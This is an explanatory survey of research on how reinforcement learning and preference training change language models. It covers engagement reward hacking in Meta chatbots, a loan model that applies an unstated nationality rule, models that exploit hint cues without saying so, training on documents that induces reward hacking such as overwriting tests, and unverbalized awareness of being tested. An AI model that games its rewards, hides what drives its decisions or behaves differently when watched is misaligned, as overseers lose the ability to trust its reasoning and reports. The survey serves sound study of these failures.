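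A later study at Meta used real users. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict whether a reply from the Meta AI chatbot would get a heart emoji, as about one in a thousand did. They combined it with two reward models based on annotators' ratings, one for helpfulness and one for safety. They then tested three versions of the chatbot, each on at least a million prompts from users:

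| Weight on hearts | Heart reactions | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The replies became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get a heart, because people often end a conversation with a heart. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was still writing. Han and colleagues didn't measure accuracy, so their results show reward hacking but not that the chatbot misled anyone. The increase in hearts was also small in absolute terms, from about 0.10% to 0.13% of replies.

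Another Meta team relied mainly on annotators. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 versions of a model for chatting with fictional characters. They found users' reactions too noisy for the main reward, and used predicted reactions only to help choose training examples. The main reward came from trained annotators, who compared replies by how engaging they were, not by whether they were true. Even so, the model learned to exploit this reward. A reward model scored the twelfth version higher in more than 70% of comparisons, but users engaged with it less than before. The team traced part of the problem to too many emojis, and from then on treated a win rate above 65% in these comparisons as a warning sign.

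## Reasoning that the grader does not see

People and reward models could read the repeated goodbyes and emojis in the replies of Meta's chatbots, but the process that leads to a reply is harder to see. A model may write out part of its reasoning before the answer, as a chain of thought, which the grader may or may not read. The rest happens in the network's hidden states and produces no text. Training can change any of this, but a reward acts directly only on text that the grader reads.

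### Direct and indirect effects

Suppose a model writes reasoning $z$ followed by an answer $y$, and the grader scores only the answer. The reweighting formula from the first section then applies to the reasoning and the answer together. Two lines of reasoning that end in the same answer get the same reward, so training multiplies their probabilities by the same factor. If one was three times as likely as the other before training, it still is afterwards. In symbols, $\pi^*(z\mid x,y) = \pi_0(z\mid x,y)$.

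The overall mix of reasoning can still change, because some reasoning appears more often with some answers than with others. For example, a model might approve a certain loan application half the time, citing the applicant's steady job in 60% of its approvals and 20% of its rejections, or 40% of its responses overall. If training rewards approval until the model always approves, the model will cite the job in 60% of its responses, even though the grader never read the reasoning. Rewards for correct answers can strengthen self-checking in the same indirect way, as the next section explains.

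A grader that reads the reasoning can also score it directly. If it takes off 0.5 points whenever the model cites the job, and $\tau = 0.5$, training divides the odds of citing it by $e$. The share of approvals that cite the job then falls from 60% to about 36%. The job may still influence the decision as much as before, since the penalty applies only to the sentence about it.

Penalising what a model writes in its reasoning does not guarantee a change in what it does. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams studied models that had learned to add more type hints (labels for kinds of data) to their code when a task looked like a test. Removing every detected remark about being tested from the reasoning still left a difference of 7.0 percentage points between test-like and ordinary tasks. In a smaller model, the difference was 65.3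 points.

Hidden states do not appear in the formula. It describes how often a model writes each text, and many different networks could write the same texts equally often. A reward favours one hidden computation over another only if the two lead to different graded text. (Training may also change a hidden computation by accident, through carry-over from other prompts.)

### A loan officer with an unstated rule

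In *Do models say what they learn?*, Arditi, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model mentions a rule it has just learned from rewards for its answers. They gave Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model, short descriptions of people applying for a $5,000 loan, including each applicant's age, gender, nationality, education, occupation, income and expenses. They asked the model to assess whether the applicant was likely to repay, write out its reasoning, and recommend approval or rejection.

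The researchers then trained the model with reinforcement learning, treating approval as correct for every Canadian and rejection as correct for every American. A correct recommendation earned up to 2 points. Following the required format and giving a valid recommendation earned up to 0.5 points each. The content of the reasoning did not affect the reward. Automatic checks assigned the scores, so this was not preference training, but a rater who read only the final recommendations would create the same incentives.

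The model learned the rule within about 150 training steps and followed it on about 99.5% of 2,000 new applications. Nationality appeared in 43.9% of its responses, compared with 42.8% before training, mostly in summaries of the application and never as a stated reason.

In one test, two loan applications differed only in nationality. Both came from a 65-year-old man who spent $1,090 a year more than he earned. For the Canadian, the model called the deficit a minor concern and the loan small compared with his income. For the American, it warned about retirement and financial strain, and called the same loan a significant portion of his income.

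The formula predicts this pattern. Before training, the model already had typical reasons for approving people and for rejecting them. Training changed which decision the model made for each nationality, and the model still gave its usual reasons for that decision, so it did not have to learn to hide anything.

Arditi and colleagues repeated the experiment with rules about gender, age, education, occupation and net income, and the model learned all but one of them. Training on the gender rule raised the share of responses that mentioned gender from about 75% to about 98%, but the model still rarely gave gender as a reason. Across the rules, the rate at which the model gave the deciding attribute as a reason changed only modestly. It tended to rise if giving that reason had been associated with correct answers before training, and to fall if it had been associated with wrong ones. The steady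 job in the invented example became more common for the same reason.

Even these modest rates overstate how informative the reasoning was. When the rule was to approve only people who spent more than they earned, the model said a $90 surplus left little room for more debt and called a $940 deficit insignificant. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, counted such responses as using net income, although a reader could not have worked out the rule from either one.

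The researchers also tested whether the recommendation depended on the written reasoning. They took 1,200 responses that did not mention nationality, switched the nationality in the application, and had the model make a new recommendation from the old reasoning. About 85% of the recommendations stayed the same. That share fell to 75% when the model could first add to the old reasoning, and to 37% when it kept only the first half and rewrote the rest.

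The reasoning affected the recommendation, but the applicant's nationality determined which reasoning the model wrote. One reader of the study commented that the model may use the reasoning only as a shortcut. The reasoning never conflicted with nationality during training, so the model had no incentive to learn to ignore it. Longer or more varied training might remove the recommendation's dependence on the reasoning.

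Arditi and colleagues describe their work as preliminary and below publication standard. They tested one chat model, whose earlier training may have discouraged it from openly using nationality or gender. The rules were also simple enough to apply without writing anything down. The researchers expect complex strategies to need written steps, but it is unclear how complex a strategy can become before it needs them. A bank could also catch this particular rule by comparing approval rates across nationalities, if it thought to check.

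Ordinary models are also influenced by details they don't mention, though much more weakly. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions by changing one detail of an application at a time. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when the application said the applicant belonged to a minority religion. When this detail changed the decision, the model cited religion in only 12.4% of its responses. In the hiring test, the reasoning model QwQ-32B favoured applicants who spoke Spanish by 4.0 percentage points, usually without saying so, whereas most of the other models cited the language. The study didn't test the models as they were before post-training, so it can't show where these influences came from.

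### Training a model to acknowledge influences

The loan model never gave nationality as a reason, so reinforcement learning had no such statements to make more common. Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tried to supply them in advance. They used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and multiple-choice questions with a cue that pointed to a wrong answer, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A". Their method had three steps:

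1. The model answers each question with and without the cue. If the cue changes its answer, a judge checks whether the reasoning says so.
2. If it doesn't, Claude Sonnet 4 takes the reasoning that the model wrote without the cue and edits it to reach the cued answer and name the cue as the reason.
3. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on these edited examples, mixed with examples in which the cue made no difference.

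The researchers then ran reinforcement learning with a deliberately flawed automatic reward. On 90% of the questions a cue was present, and the wrong answer it pointed to earned the reward. They compared the result with two other models. One went straight to reinforcement learning, and the other first had fine-tuning that taught it to ignore cues. The table covers five kinds of cue that did not appear in the fine-tuning:

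| Fine-tuning before reinforcement learning | Cue acknowledged, before | Cue acknowledged, after | Unacknowledged use, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 11% | 88% |
| Ignoring cues | 4% | 1% | 99% |
| Acknowledging cues | 43% | 94% | 6% |

The acknowledgement rates are shares of the answers that a cue influenced, while the last column is a share of all answers. After reinforcement learning, all three models followed the cues at least 99% of the time. The fine-tuning therefore did not stop the model from exploiting the flawed reward, but it made the exploitation visible. Training the model to ignore cues worked better at first, but training on the flawed reward then led it to use them again, almost always without acknowledging them.

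The reweighting formula doesn't fully explain the rise from 43% to 94%, because it holds constant the mix of reasoning behind each answer to a given question. The cues may at first have swayed the model mainly on hard questions, where it could reach a wrong answer without mentioning them. On easy questions, the model may have been likely to reach the rewarded answer only by citing the cue. Carry-over between questions could also have contributed to the rise.

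By the end of training, the model acknowledged cues almost indiscriminately. Turpin and colleagues measured how well the acknowledgements distinguished answers influenced by a cue from other answers, with guessing scoring 50%. The score rose from 68% to 77% during reinforcement learning, then fell to 57%. The acknowledgements also became less informative, and the model often wrote only that there was a hint. In a further run, the researchers left three cues out of both kinds of training. The rate of unacknowledged use for these cues was 15%, compared with 63% without the fine-tuning. However, all the cues were fairly similar, and it may be harder to train a model to describe an unusual exploit. The researchers also warn that a model that discusses exploits in its reasoning might discover ones it would otherwise have missed.

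### Telling the reward model what drove the answer

A different remedy changes the information the grader receives. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, studied preference training with reward models that read only the prompt and the response. Their maths prompts contained a "math book" of solved problems, including the one the model had to solve, and an instruction not to use the solutions.

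Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct used the solutions despite the instruction not to. Its accuracy was 18.1 percentage points higher with the correct solution than with an unrelated one, but the share of responses that acknowledged using the solutions differed by only 1.6 points. The reward model gave lower scores to responses that admitted it, because they had broken the instruction. Correct answers without an admission still scored highly, so the model could get the highest reward by using the solution without saying so.

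Choosing the highest-scoring of 16 responses raised accuracy from 74.7% to 93.3%, while acknowledgements fell from 2.2% to 1.2%. Better reasoning could account for some of the extra accuracy, so a second task used a preference that the model should not have followed. The model had to choose "his" or "her" in sentences about people's jobs without relying on stereotypes. Selecting responses with the same reward model raised stereotyped choices from 56.9% to 73.1%.

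To give the reward model better evidence, Ferreira and colleagues had Llama answer each prompt again without the forbidden information. They replaced the relevant solution with an unrelated one, or the job with a neutral word such as "person". If the answer changed, they added a sentence to the original response stating that the model had used the solutions or a stereotype, so that the reward model could give the response a lower score. In a stricter version, they added the sentence only if the original answer was correct (or stereotyped) and the new one was not.

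They used the scores to build preference pairs for DPO, taking the best and worst of ten responses to each prompt. The table shows the share of test prompts on which the trained model depended on the forbidden information without acknowledging it, based on the majority of 16 responses:

| Training | Maths | Pronouns |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6% | 12.7% |
| DPO, text only | 39.0% | 26.0% |
| DPO, added sentence | 34.6% | 11.1% |
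| DPO, added sentence (stricter) | 34.3% | 15.2% |

Ordinary preference training made unacknowledged use more common. The added sentence reversed some of that increase in maths and most or all of it in the pronoun task. Across two reward models and two ways of generating answers, it helped in 14 of 16 comparisons, and the other two were both in maths.

This remedy makes the reward depend directly on what influenced the answer. But the researchers knew which information to remove, and they trained and tested the model with much the same comparison, so the results don't show whether the method would work for an influence nobody had thought of, such as nationality in a loan application.

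Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, reward a model's reasoning when it helps a second model predict the first model's answer to a changed question. If a cue such as a professor's opinion swayed the answer, reasoning that mentions this influence helps the second model predict the answer without the cue. Reasoning that wrongly attributes the answer to the cue doesn't help, so the reward also discourages false reports of influence. The second model became better at detecting the influence of cues, by 35 points on a scale that counts both missed influences and false alarms. In a direct comparison, the gain was 27 points, against 5 for the method of Turpin and colleagues.

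The improvement did not carry over from cues that argue for an answer to cues that argue against one, and it was only about 2 points on more general changes to questions. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) reports that shortcuts also become more visible when training makes the information behind an answer pass through the written reasoning.

### Knowledge that is in neither the prompt nor the reasoning

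All of these tests change something in the prompt. A model can also act on facts from its training that appear in neither the prompt nor its written reasoning, which is called out-of-context reasoning. Berglund, Stickland and colleagues demonstrated this in *Taken out of context* (2023) with seven fictional chatbots, including Pangolin, which answers every question in German.

The researchers fine-tuned models on descriptions such as "The Pangolin AI replies in German", with no examples of Pangolin's answers. They then asked the models in English how Pangolin would answer a question about, say, the weather. The models had to answer without a chain of thought. To succeed, a model had to recall the description and act on it, since the prompt did not mention German.

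After training on 300 copies of one description per chatbot, GPT-3 performed the right task at most 6% of the time, compared with 2% before training, and the researchers attributed the difference to noise. With 300 different paraphrases instead of identical copies, it succeeded 17% of the time. Larger models did better when the data also included examples from other fictional chatbots. Even small models could learn to repeat the descriptions, but acting on them was harder.

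In a harder version, the prompt named only the company that made the chatbot, so the model had to combine "Latent AI makes Pangolin" with "Pangolin answers in German". The best average score was 9%, though one prompt got GPT-3 models to answer in German most of the time.

Berglund and colleagues also showed how such knowledge can affect later training. They rewarded LLaMA-7B for film reviews written in the role of Pangolin, with up to 1 point for a positive tone and 10 points for writing in German. After 500 training steps, a model whose earlier training documents included some about Pangolin wrote in German 88% of the time and earned 9.16 points on average. A model trained on the same documents, except those about Pangolin, never learned to earn the larger reward and averaged 0.94 points.

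Both models had the same reward and were able to write German. Reading about Pangolin made German answers common enough for the grader to score some of them, and the reward then made them more common. After this training, the model tended to answer in German even when the prompt named a different chatbot, so the behaviour no longer depended on the description of Pangolin.

### Documents about reward hacking

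In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tried the same idea with descriptions of real misbehaviour. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write two large sets of documents about Claude. One set claimed that Claude always exploits flaws in its reward when it can, and the other that it never does. Both discussed reward hacking in general terms but contained no examples of a model doing it. The researchers then continued pretraining several models on one set or the other.

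The test tasks gave the models some encouragement to cheat. One asked for a highly persuasive phone review, where a model might exaggerate or leave out known faults. In a base model of Anthropic's Haiku series, the documents that described cheating raised the rate of reward hacking from 4.1% to 7.2%, and the other set lowered it to 2.9%. The largest model showed a similar pattern, but the first set did not raise the rate in one model, and the second set did not lower it in another.

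The first set of documents also changed the models' scratchpad reasoning. The Haiku model wrote about maximising its reward in 4.5% of cases, up from 0.1%. Severe cheating remained very rare. After reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct formatting, the model tried to overwrite the tests that graded its code in 0.09% of cases, compared with 0.02% without the documents.

Hu and colleagues then applied more realistic post-training. They trained some versions of the Haiku model with supervised fine-tuning and others with reinforcement learning, in which a preference model scored answers for being helpful, honest and harmless. Within measurement error, every kind of post-training removed the increase in attempts to overwrite tests. The increase in deceptive behaviour on the other tasks also disappeared, except that one form of reinforcement learning left deceptive reasoning at 1.5%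 instead of 0.1%.

Smaller effects remained. Models trained on documents about cheating still cheated slightly more after every kind of post-training, although some differences may be due to chance. The documents describing honest behaviour still reduced cheating after reinforcement learning, but not after supervised fine-tuning. In most versions, one set of documents or the other still affected how often the model tailored political answers to the user's views. The exception was fine-tuning on Anthropic's production data, after which neither set had a significant effect.

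The researchers suggest that supervised fine-tuning removed more because it trains on answers from outside the model, while reinforcement learning trains on the model's own answers. The odds formula fits this explanation. If documents double the odds of a behaviour and later training divides those odds by ten, the model still has twice the odds of one that had the same later training but never read the documents. The absolute difference may be too small to notice.

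In a further experiment, Hu and colleagues first used supervised fine-tuning to reduce reasoning about reward to very low levels in all models, then trained them in an environment that accepted cheating. Cheating increased in every model, but those previously trained on documents about cheating wrote much more about maximising their reward. The fine-tuning had therefore suppressed this effect of the documents without removing it.

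Hu and colleagues call these results preliminary. They trained the models on around 100 million tokens of documents at the end of pretraining, a far higher concentration than in any ordinary training set, and this made the models somewhat less capable. They also tested supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning separately, whereas companies usually apply both, which would probably remove more of the documents' effect.

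In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) applied two stages of training to models with 6.9 billion parameters that they had pretrained from scratch. The models chose between two actions in scenarios about matters such as deception and avoiding shutdown. A model with ordinary pretraining data chose the harmful action 45% of the time. When about 1% of the data described AI systems behaving well in similar scenarios, the rate was 9%. On questions that the documents had not covered, it was 6% instead of 40%.

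Both models then went through the same SFT and DPO. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the first chose the harmful action 34% of the time and the second 9%. This difference may have remained because little of the preference data was relevant. Only about a tenth of the 270,000 pairs concerned safety, and most of those dealt with misuse by people rather than AI systems seeking power. The reward gap may therefore have been close to zero on the test scenarios.

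Before post-training, a model whose pretraining data included extra documents about AI systems behaving badly chose the harmful action 51% of the time, more often than the model with ordinary data. But after post-training, it chose that action less often than the other model. Tice and colleagues suggest that more exposure to bad behaviour in pretraining may make that behaviour easier for later training to target. Pretraining data therefore affects what preference training does to a model, but not always in the obvious direction.

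### Can training penalise unexpressed awareness?

Pretraining data includes facts about how developers train and test language models. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) argue that better logical reasoning will help models use these facts to work out their own situation, including whether they are being tested. They claim that RLHF can penalise a model for expressing this awareness but "cannot penalize *unexpressed* awareness", and that it may teach the model to conceal what it knows. Their position paper reports no experiments and does not claim that current models are dangerously aware.

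The claim is too strong if the awareness changes answers that the grader scores. In the loan study, rewarding only the answers taught the model a rule that it never stated, and the results were essentially the same when the rule favoured Americans. Rewarding equal treatment of both nationalities should therefore be able to remove the rule from the model's decisions, even if no grader reads about it. Similarly, if a model gave careless answers whenever it recognised a test, those answers would score badly and become rarer.

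Such a reward would not determine what changed inside the network. The model might stop recognising tests, or it might still recognise them and answer carefully anyway, and both would earn the same score. The studies of toxicity in GPT-2 found a change of the second kind, in which DPO made abusive text rarer but left much of the capacity to produce it.

Awareness of being tested may also improve a model's scores, in which case training would reinforce it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence on whether awareness changes behaviour as mixed, but cites one study in which models scored as safer after fine-tuning on documents about how evaluations work, although the models never said that they recognised a test. This resembles the Pangolin experiment, with safe answers in place of German ones. A grader that prefers safe answers would reward the improvement whether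 it came from a general tendency to be safe or from recognising the test.

The claim is sound when awareness makes no difference to any graded text. If a model recognised tests but gave the same answers in and out of them throughout training, the reward gap would be zero, so the reward would not discourage the awareness. That awareness might still affect the model's behaviour in situations that training never covered, such as the agent tasks discussed later. Unstated awareness occurs in commercial models. Anthropic's researchers report on the Transformer Circuits Thread that they examined Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, using a method that translates hidden states into words, and found cases in which the model had apparently recognised a test without saying so.

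Saying "cannot" also assumes that the grader reads only the model's text. Ferreira and colleagues' preference training used evidence about what had influenced an answer, and Prasad and colleagues used hidden states to compute rewards that discourage hallucination. A similar reward could in principle target a model's unexpressed awareness of being tested, but it would need a reliable detector, and developers rarely know for certain when a model has this awareness. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model that provides known cases because it writes an unrelated marker whenever it recognises a test, but never mentions the test in words.

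## Self-checking and backtracking in small reasoning models

The rules in the loan study were simple enough for the model to apply without writing anything down. Harder problems often need written steps, so rewarding right answers can strengthen the habits that lead to them, such as checking a result or abandoning a failing approach. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, studied this in two small base models, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B.

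The experiments used reinforcement learning (RL) with verifiable rewards, not preference training. They involved no comparisons between answers and no reward model. A program gave 1 point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one, with a bonus of 0.1 for the correct format.

### The Countdown experiment

The models played Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers with the four basic arithmetic operations to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. A player might work backwards from 32 by noticing that it is 8 × 4 (backward chaining), and then aim to make 8 from the other numbers (subgoal setting). The player might then try 25 − 30 + 3, check it and find that it gives −2 (verification), and switch to 30 − 25 + 3 (backtracking).

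Gandhi and colleagues trained both models for 250 steps, with four attempts at each puzzle. Both began with similarly low accuracy. Around step 30, Qwen's responses became much longer and its accuracy started to climb. It finished at about 60%, compared with 30% for Llama.

To find out why, the researchers used GPT-4o-mini to count how often each of the four habits occurred in the models' responses. Before training, Qwen already showed all four more often than Llama, and its improvement during training coincided with a rise in verification and backtracking. Llama showed little of either throughout. Size alone did not make up for this, since even Llama-3.1-70B rarely backtracked.

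The counts cover only what a model writes. Late in training, Qwen stopped writing comments such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high" and tried one expression after another until one worked. It was still rejecting wrong results, but a count of explicit checks could miss that.

The odds formula shows how training can encourage checking even when the grader doesn't score it. Suppose a model checks its work in 20% of its responses to a puzzle, and 30% of those responses are correct, compared with 15% of the rest. If only correct answers earn a point and training is strong, the average exponentiated reward is about twice as high for responses that include a check. The odds of checking therefore double, and the model checks in 33% of its responses. A model that practically never checks gains nothing this way, even if checking would be useful.

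### Teaching Llama the habits first

Qwen and Llama differ in many ways, so the comparison alone can't show that the habits caused the improvement. Gandhi and colleagues therefore had Claude 3.5 Sonnet work through 1,200 puzzles using specified habits, then fine-tuned Llama on 1,000 of these examples before running the same RL. Llama then matched or exceeded Qwen's original performance.

All the successful sets of examples included backtracking. When the examples showed all four habits, RL made backtracking and verification more common but subgoal setting and backward chaining less common. When the examples paired backtracking with just subgoal setting or just backward chaining, the model kept using that second habit through training.

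To test whether Llama had instead benefited from learning to write longer responses, the researchers fine-tuned it on examples with empty reasoning, or with the reasoning replaced by meaningless filler of the same length. After RL, both versions reached only about 30 to 35%.

They also fine-tuned Llama on examples that showed all four habits but ended in wrong answers. After RL, it did as well as it had with correct examples. Supervised fine-tuning had made the habits common, so RL could reward them whenever they led to a right answer. The quality of the examples may still have mattered, because they came from a much stronger model, and a solution with a wrong answer can still contain correct arithmetic and sensible choices.

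The examples all came from Countdown, so Gandhi and colleagues also tried web pages, though they found that backtracking and verification were rare even in those about mathematics. They selected pages that contained these habits, had a larger Qwen model rewrite them as questions with reasoning and answers, and continued Llama's pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of the result. After RL, Llama performed about as well as Qwen. Training on similar text without the habits helped little. The final test was still Countdown, so the experiment shows that Llama can learn the habits from other material, but not that RL improves them in other subjects.

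### Preference pairs sorted by the final answer

Preference training can use the same kind of check. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) had Llama-2-70B-chat write 30 solutions to each of about 7,500 school mathematics problems from GSM8K. They paired solutions that ended in the right answer with solutions that did not, and trained the model to prefer the former. They also added human-written solutions to the preferred group so that problems the model never solved could still produce pairs.

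Ordinary DPO raised accuracy on new problems from 55.6% to 61.8%, slightly less than supervised fine-tuning on the human-written solutions (63.5%). During DPO, the preferred solutions themselves became less likely, as in Razin and colleagues' experiments. Pang and colleagues therefore added a term that rewards the model for keeping them likely:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} - \alpha\,\frac{\log \pi(y_w\mid x)}{|y_w|}$$

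Here $|y_w|$ is the length of the preferred solution in tokens, including its reasoning, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the new term. With the same pairs, accuracy rose to 73.1%. Three more rounds, each with new solutions from the latest model, raised it to 78.0%, 81.1% and 81.6%. Doubling the number of pairs in the first round gave only 74.8%, so new solutions from the improved model helped more than extra pairs from the old one.

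The original model already had part of this ability, scoring 70.7% when its most common answer from 32 attempts was used. The trained model scored 88.7% with the same voting method, so training did more than replace voting. Pang and colleagues did not count checks or backtracking, so their results show that preference pairs can improve reasoning, but not that they make the habits seen in Countdown more common.

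### Right answers from flawed reasoning

A grader that checks only the final answer will reward a solution whose mistakes happen to cancel. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, present one such solution, by Qwen2.5-7B, as an example of correct reasoning. The problem comes from AIME 2024, an American mathematics contest. Of the 900 residents of Aimeville, 195 own a diamond ring, 367 own golf clubs, 562 own a garden spade, and all 900 own a bag of candy hearts. Of these residents, 437 own exactly two of the four things and 234 own exactly three. The task is to find how many own all four.

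The four totals add up to 2,024, which counts people once for each thing they own. Removing the extra counts must leave 900 people, so if $X$ people own all four,

$$2024 - 437 - 2\times 234 - 3X = 900$$

and $X = 73$. The model also answered 73, but it added the totals to 1,924 instead of 2,024, and 437 and 468 to 805 instead of 905. Both sums were 100 too low, so their difference was right. Earlier in the same response, the model had twice noticed an impossible result and started again. It had the habits that Gandhi and colleagues describe and still made two errors that an answer checker would reward.

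The standard algorithm, GRPO, also gives every step in a response the same credit, as *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) points out. If the model had written the correct equation and got only the sum wrong, training would have lowered the probability of both.

Grading each step could fix both problems. A process reward model, which scores individual steps, could mark down the wrong sums and reward the equation. Preference training could do the same by comparing two possible next steps from the same partial solution. But a person or a trained model has to judge the steps, and if the model misjudges them, the policy has new errors to exploit.

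*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) mentions VinePPO, a method that estimates the value of a step by continuing the solution from there several times. The method needs only an answer checker, but it could misjudge the Aimeville solution. After the first slip, correct arithmetic leads to a wrong answer, so that slip would score badly. The second slip restores the right answer, so it would score well even though it is also an error.

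*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) tests two other properties of reasoning: how much the model's answer changes when the researchers cut the reasoning short, and whether a second model can work out the answer from the reasoning alone. Rewarding right answers does not guarantee either property, which fits the loan model's unstated rule.

### Pass@k and the case against new abilities

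Gandhi and colleagues' results suggest that RL strengthens habits a model already has. Researchers disagree about whether it can also help a model solve problems it couldn't solve before. They usually measure this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem is correct.

Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 2% of its attempts. Its pass@1 is 2%, but its pass@256 is $1 - 0.98^{256}$, or about 99%. After RL, the model solves the first problem in 90% of its attempts and never solves the second. Its pass@1 is now 45%, but its pass@256 is only 50%. The trained model is far more useful to someone who asks once, although it can solve fewer problems.

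In practice, researchers draw $n$ attempts, count the $c$ correct ones, and estimate

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ attempts picked at random are all wrong. With 2 correct attempts out of 10, pass@3 is $1 - 56/120$, or about 53%.

Yue and colleagues found the pattern from the two-problem example in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B, which they trained on 2,000 competition problems:

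| RL steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

"Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?" concludes that RL makes right answers more likely without adding new ways of reasoning. On AIME 2024, a base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, while its RL version solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

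Base models did not overtake RL models as consistently as the researchers concluded. When they compared six RL algorithms on the new problems, three scored slightly higher than the base model at pass@256, and all six did on MATH500, an easier set. The base and RL models were roughly level in those runs.

*Primitives and Paths* (2026) warns that many attempts also allow lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have about a 64% chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind right answers to the hardest problems. They found at least one valid solution from the base model for 24 of the 25 GSM8K problems they checked, and for 5 of the 6 AIME problems. The Aimeville example suggests that they may have missed some errors. Guessing is much less of a problem for their programming results, because a program is very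 unlikely to pass every test by luck.

Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's worked solutions, instead raised a Qwen model's scores at every number of attempts. *MATH-Beyond* (2025) found a similar contrast on problems that base models had failed to solve in 1,024 attempts. RL models solved a modest share of these problems and distilled models solved many more, though the models' training also differed in other ways.

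### Longer training and unfamiliar tasks

Yue and colleagues trained for at most 450 steps in their own runs, and longer training might find more solutions. ProRL, a 2025 Nvidia project, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer and reported solutions that the starting model did not find. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), whose authors include several ProRL researchers, tested this on about 3,400 questions, with up to 16,384 attempts at some of them.

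After prolonged training, the second ProRL model solved 48 questions that the starting model never solved, but it failed on 175 that the starting model had solved. On one kind of graph-colouring puzzle, the first ProRL model got 96% right on the first attempt, compared with 12% for the starting model, but both reached 100% within 2,048 attempts. On three other kinds of puzzle, the first ProRL model was still ahead at the largest number of attempts tested.

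Part of the dispute is about what counts as a new ability. If a model fails a problem 1,024 times, we can be 95% confident only that its chance of success is below about 0.3% per attempt. If RL took a solution the model produced once in a million attempts and made it routine, that would only be reweighting, but users would call it a new ability.

Some experiments show such large changes. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model solved none of the puzzles in one family, with 128 attempts at each, but solved all of them after RL in stages. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) returned to Countdown and found that RL helped a model solve puzzles with more numbers than those it had trained on, and puzzles with unfamiliar arrangements of operations. The model was combining smaller skills in new ways, which a count of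 solved puzzles doesn't show.

*Select and Improve* (2026) found that after supervised fine-tuning on problems with two linked parts, RL taught a model to solve problems with three to five. Without the two-part examples, RL did not help at all, even though the model could solve each part separately. The paper acknowledges that this result conflicts with an earlier study, in which RL taught a model to combine skills it had only used separately.

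### Results from 2026

Several 2026 studies examine where the gains come from. Yang compared 20 RL models, ranging from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, to the reasoning models they started from. When responses were limited to 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, 82% of the change in first-attempt accuracy came from whether the model finished within the limit. When models had enough room to finish, most of the gain came from answering correctly more often. Yang also counted problems on which the starting model had finished eight attempts and got all of them wrong. After subtracting cases where the reverse happened, solving these problems added at most 2.1 percentage points on any test set.

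In a separate run with an 8-billion-parameter model, Yang found that RL halved the model's use of words such as "wait" and "actually". Accuracy stayed the same on problems that the model finished both before and after training. Rewarding right answers reinforces a habit only as far as it helps the model reach them. RL made backtracking more common in Gandhi and colleagues' Llama model, but Yang's model already backtracked often, and much of this seems to have used up tokens without helping.

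*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) also found that RL mostly drew on abilities the model already had. A small Qwen model solved 29 problems only after RL, yet the original model could solve all of them within 64 attempts. But after progress had seemed to stop, another 2,000 training steps raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%.

In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary RL lowered pass@256 by an average of 0.5 percentage points across five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. If every attempt at a problem fails, GRPO has no better attempt to reinforce, so the researchers picked 20 hard problems in each of three rounds, fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions to them, and then ran RL. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points. The models solved 226 of the 538 test problems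 that they had originally failed, but failed 38 that they had originally solved.

However, some of the starting scores were strangely low. One model that DeepSeek had built for reasoning solved none of the AIME 2024 problems on its first attempt. Limits on length or format may have lowered its score, in which case part of the improvement came from learning to finish its answers.

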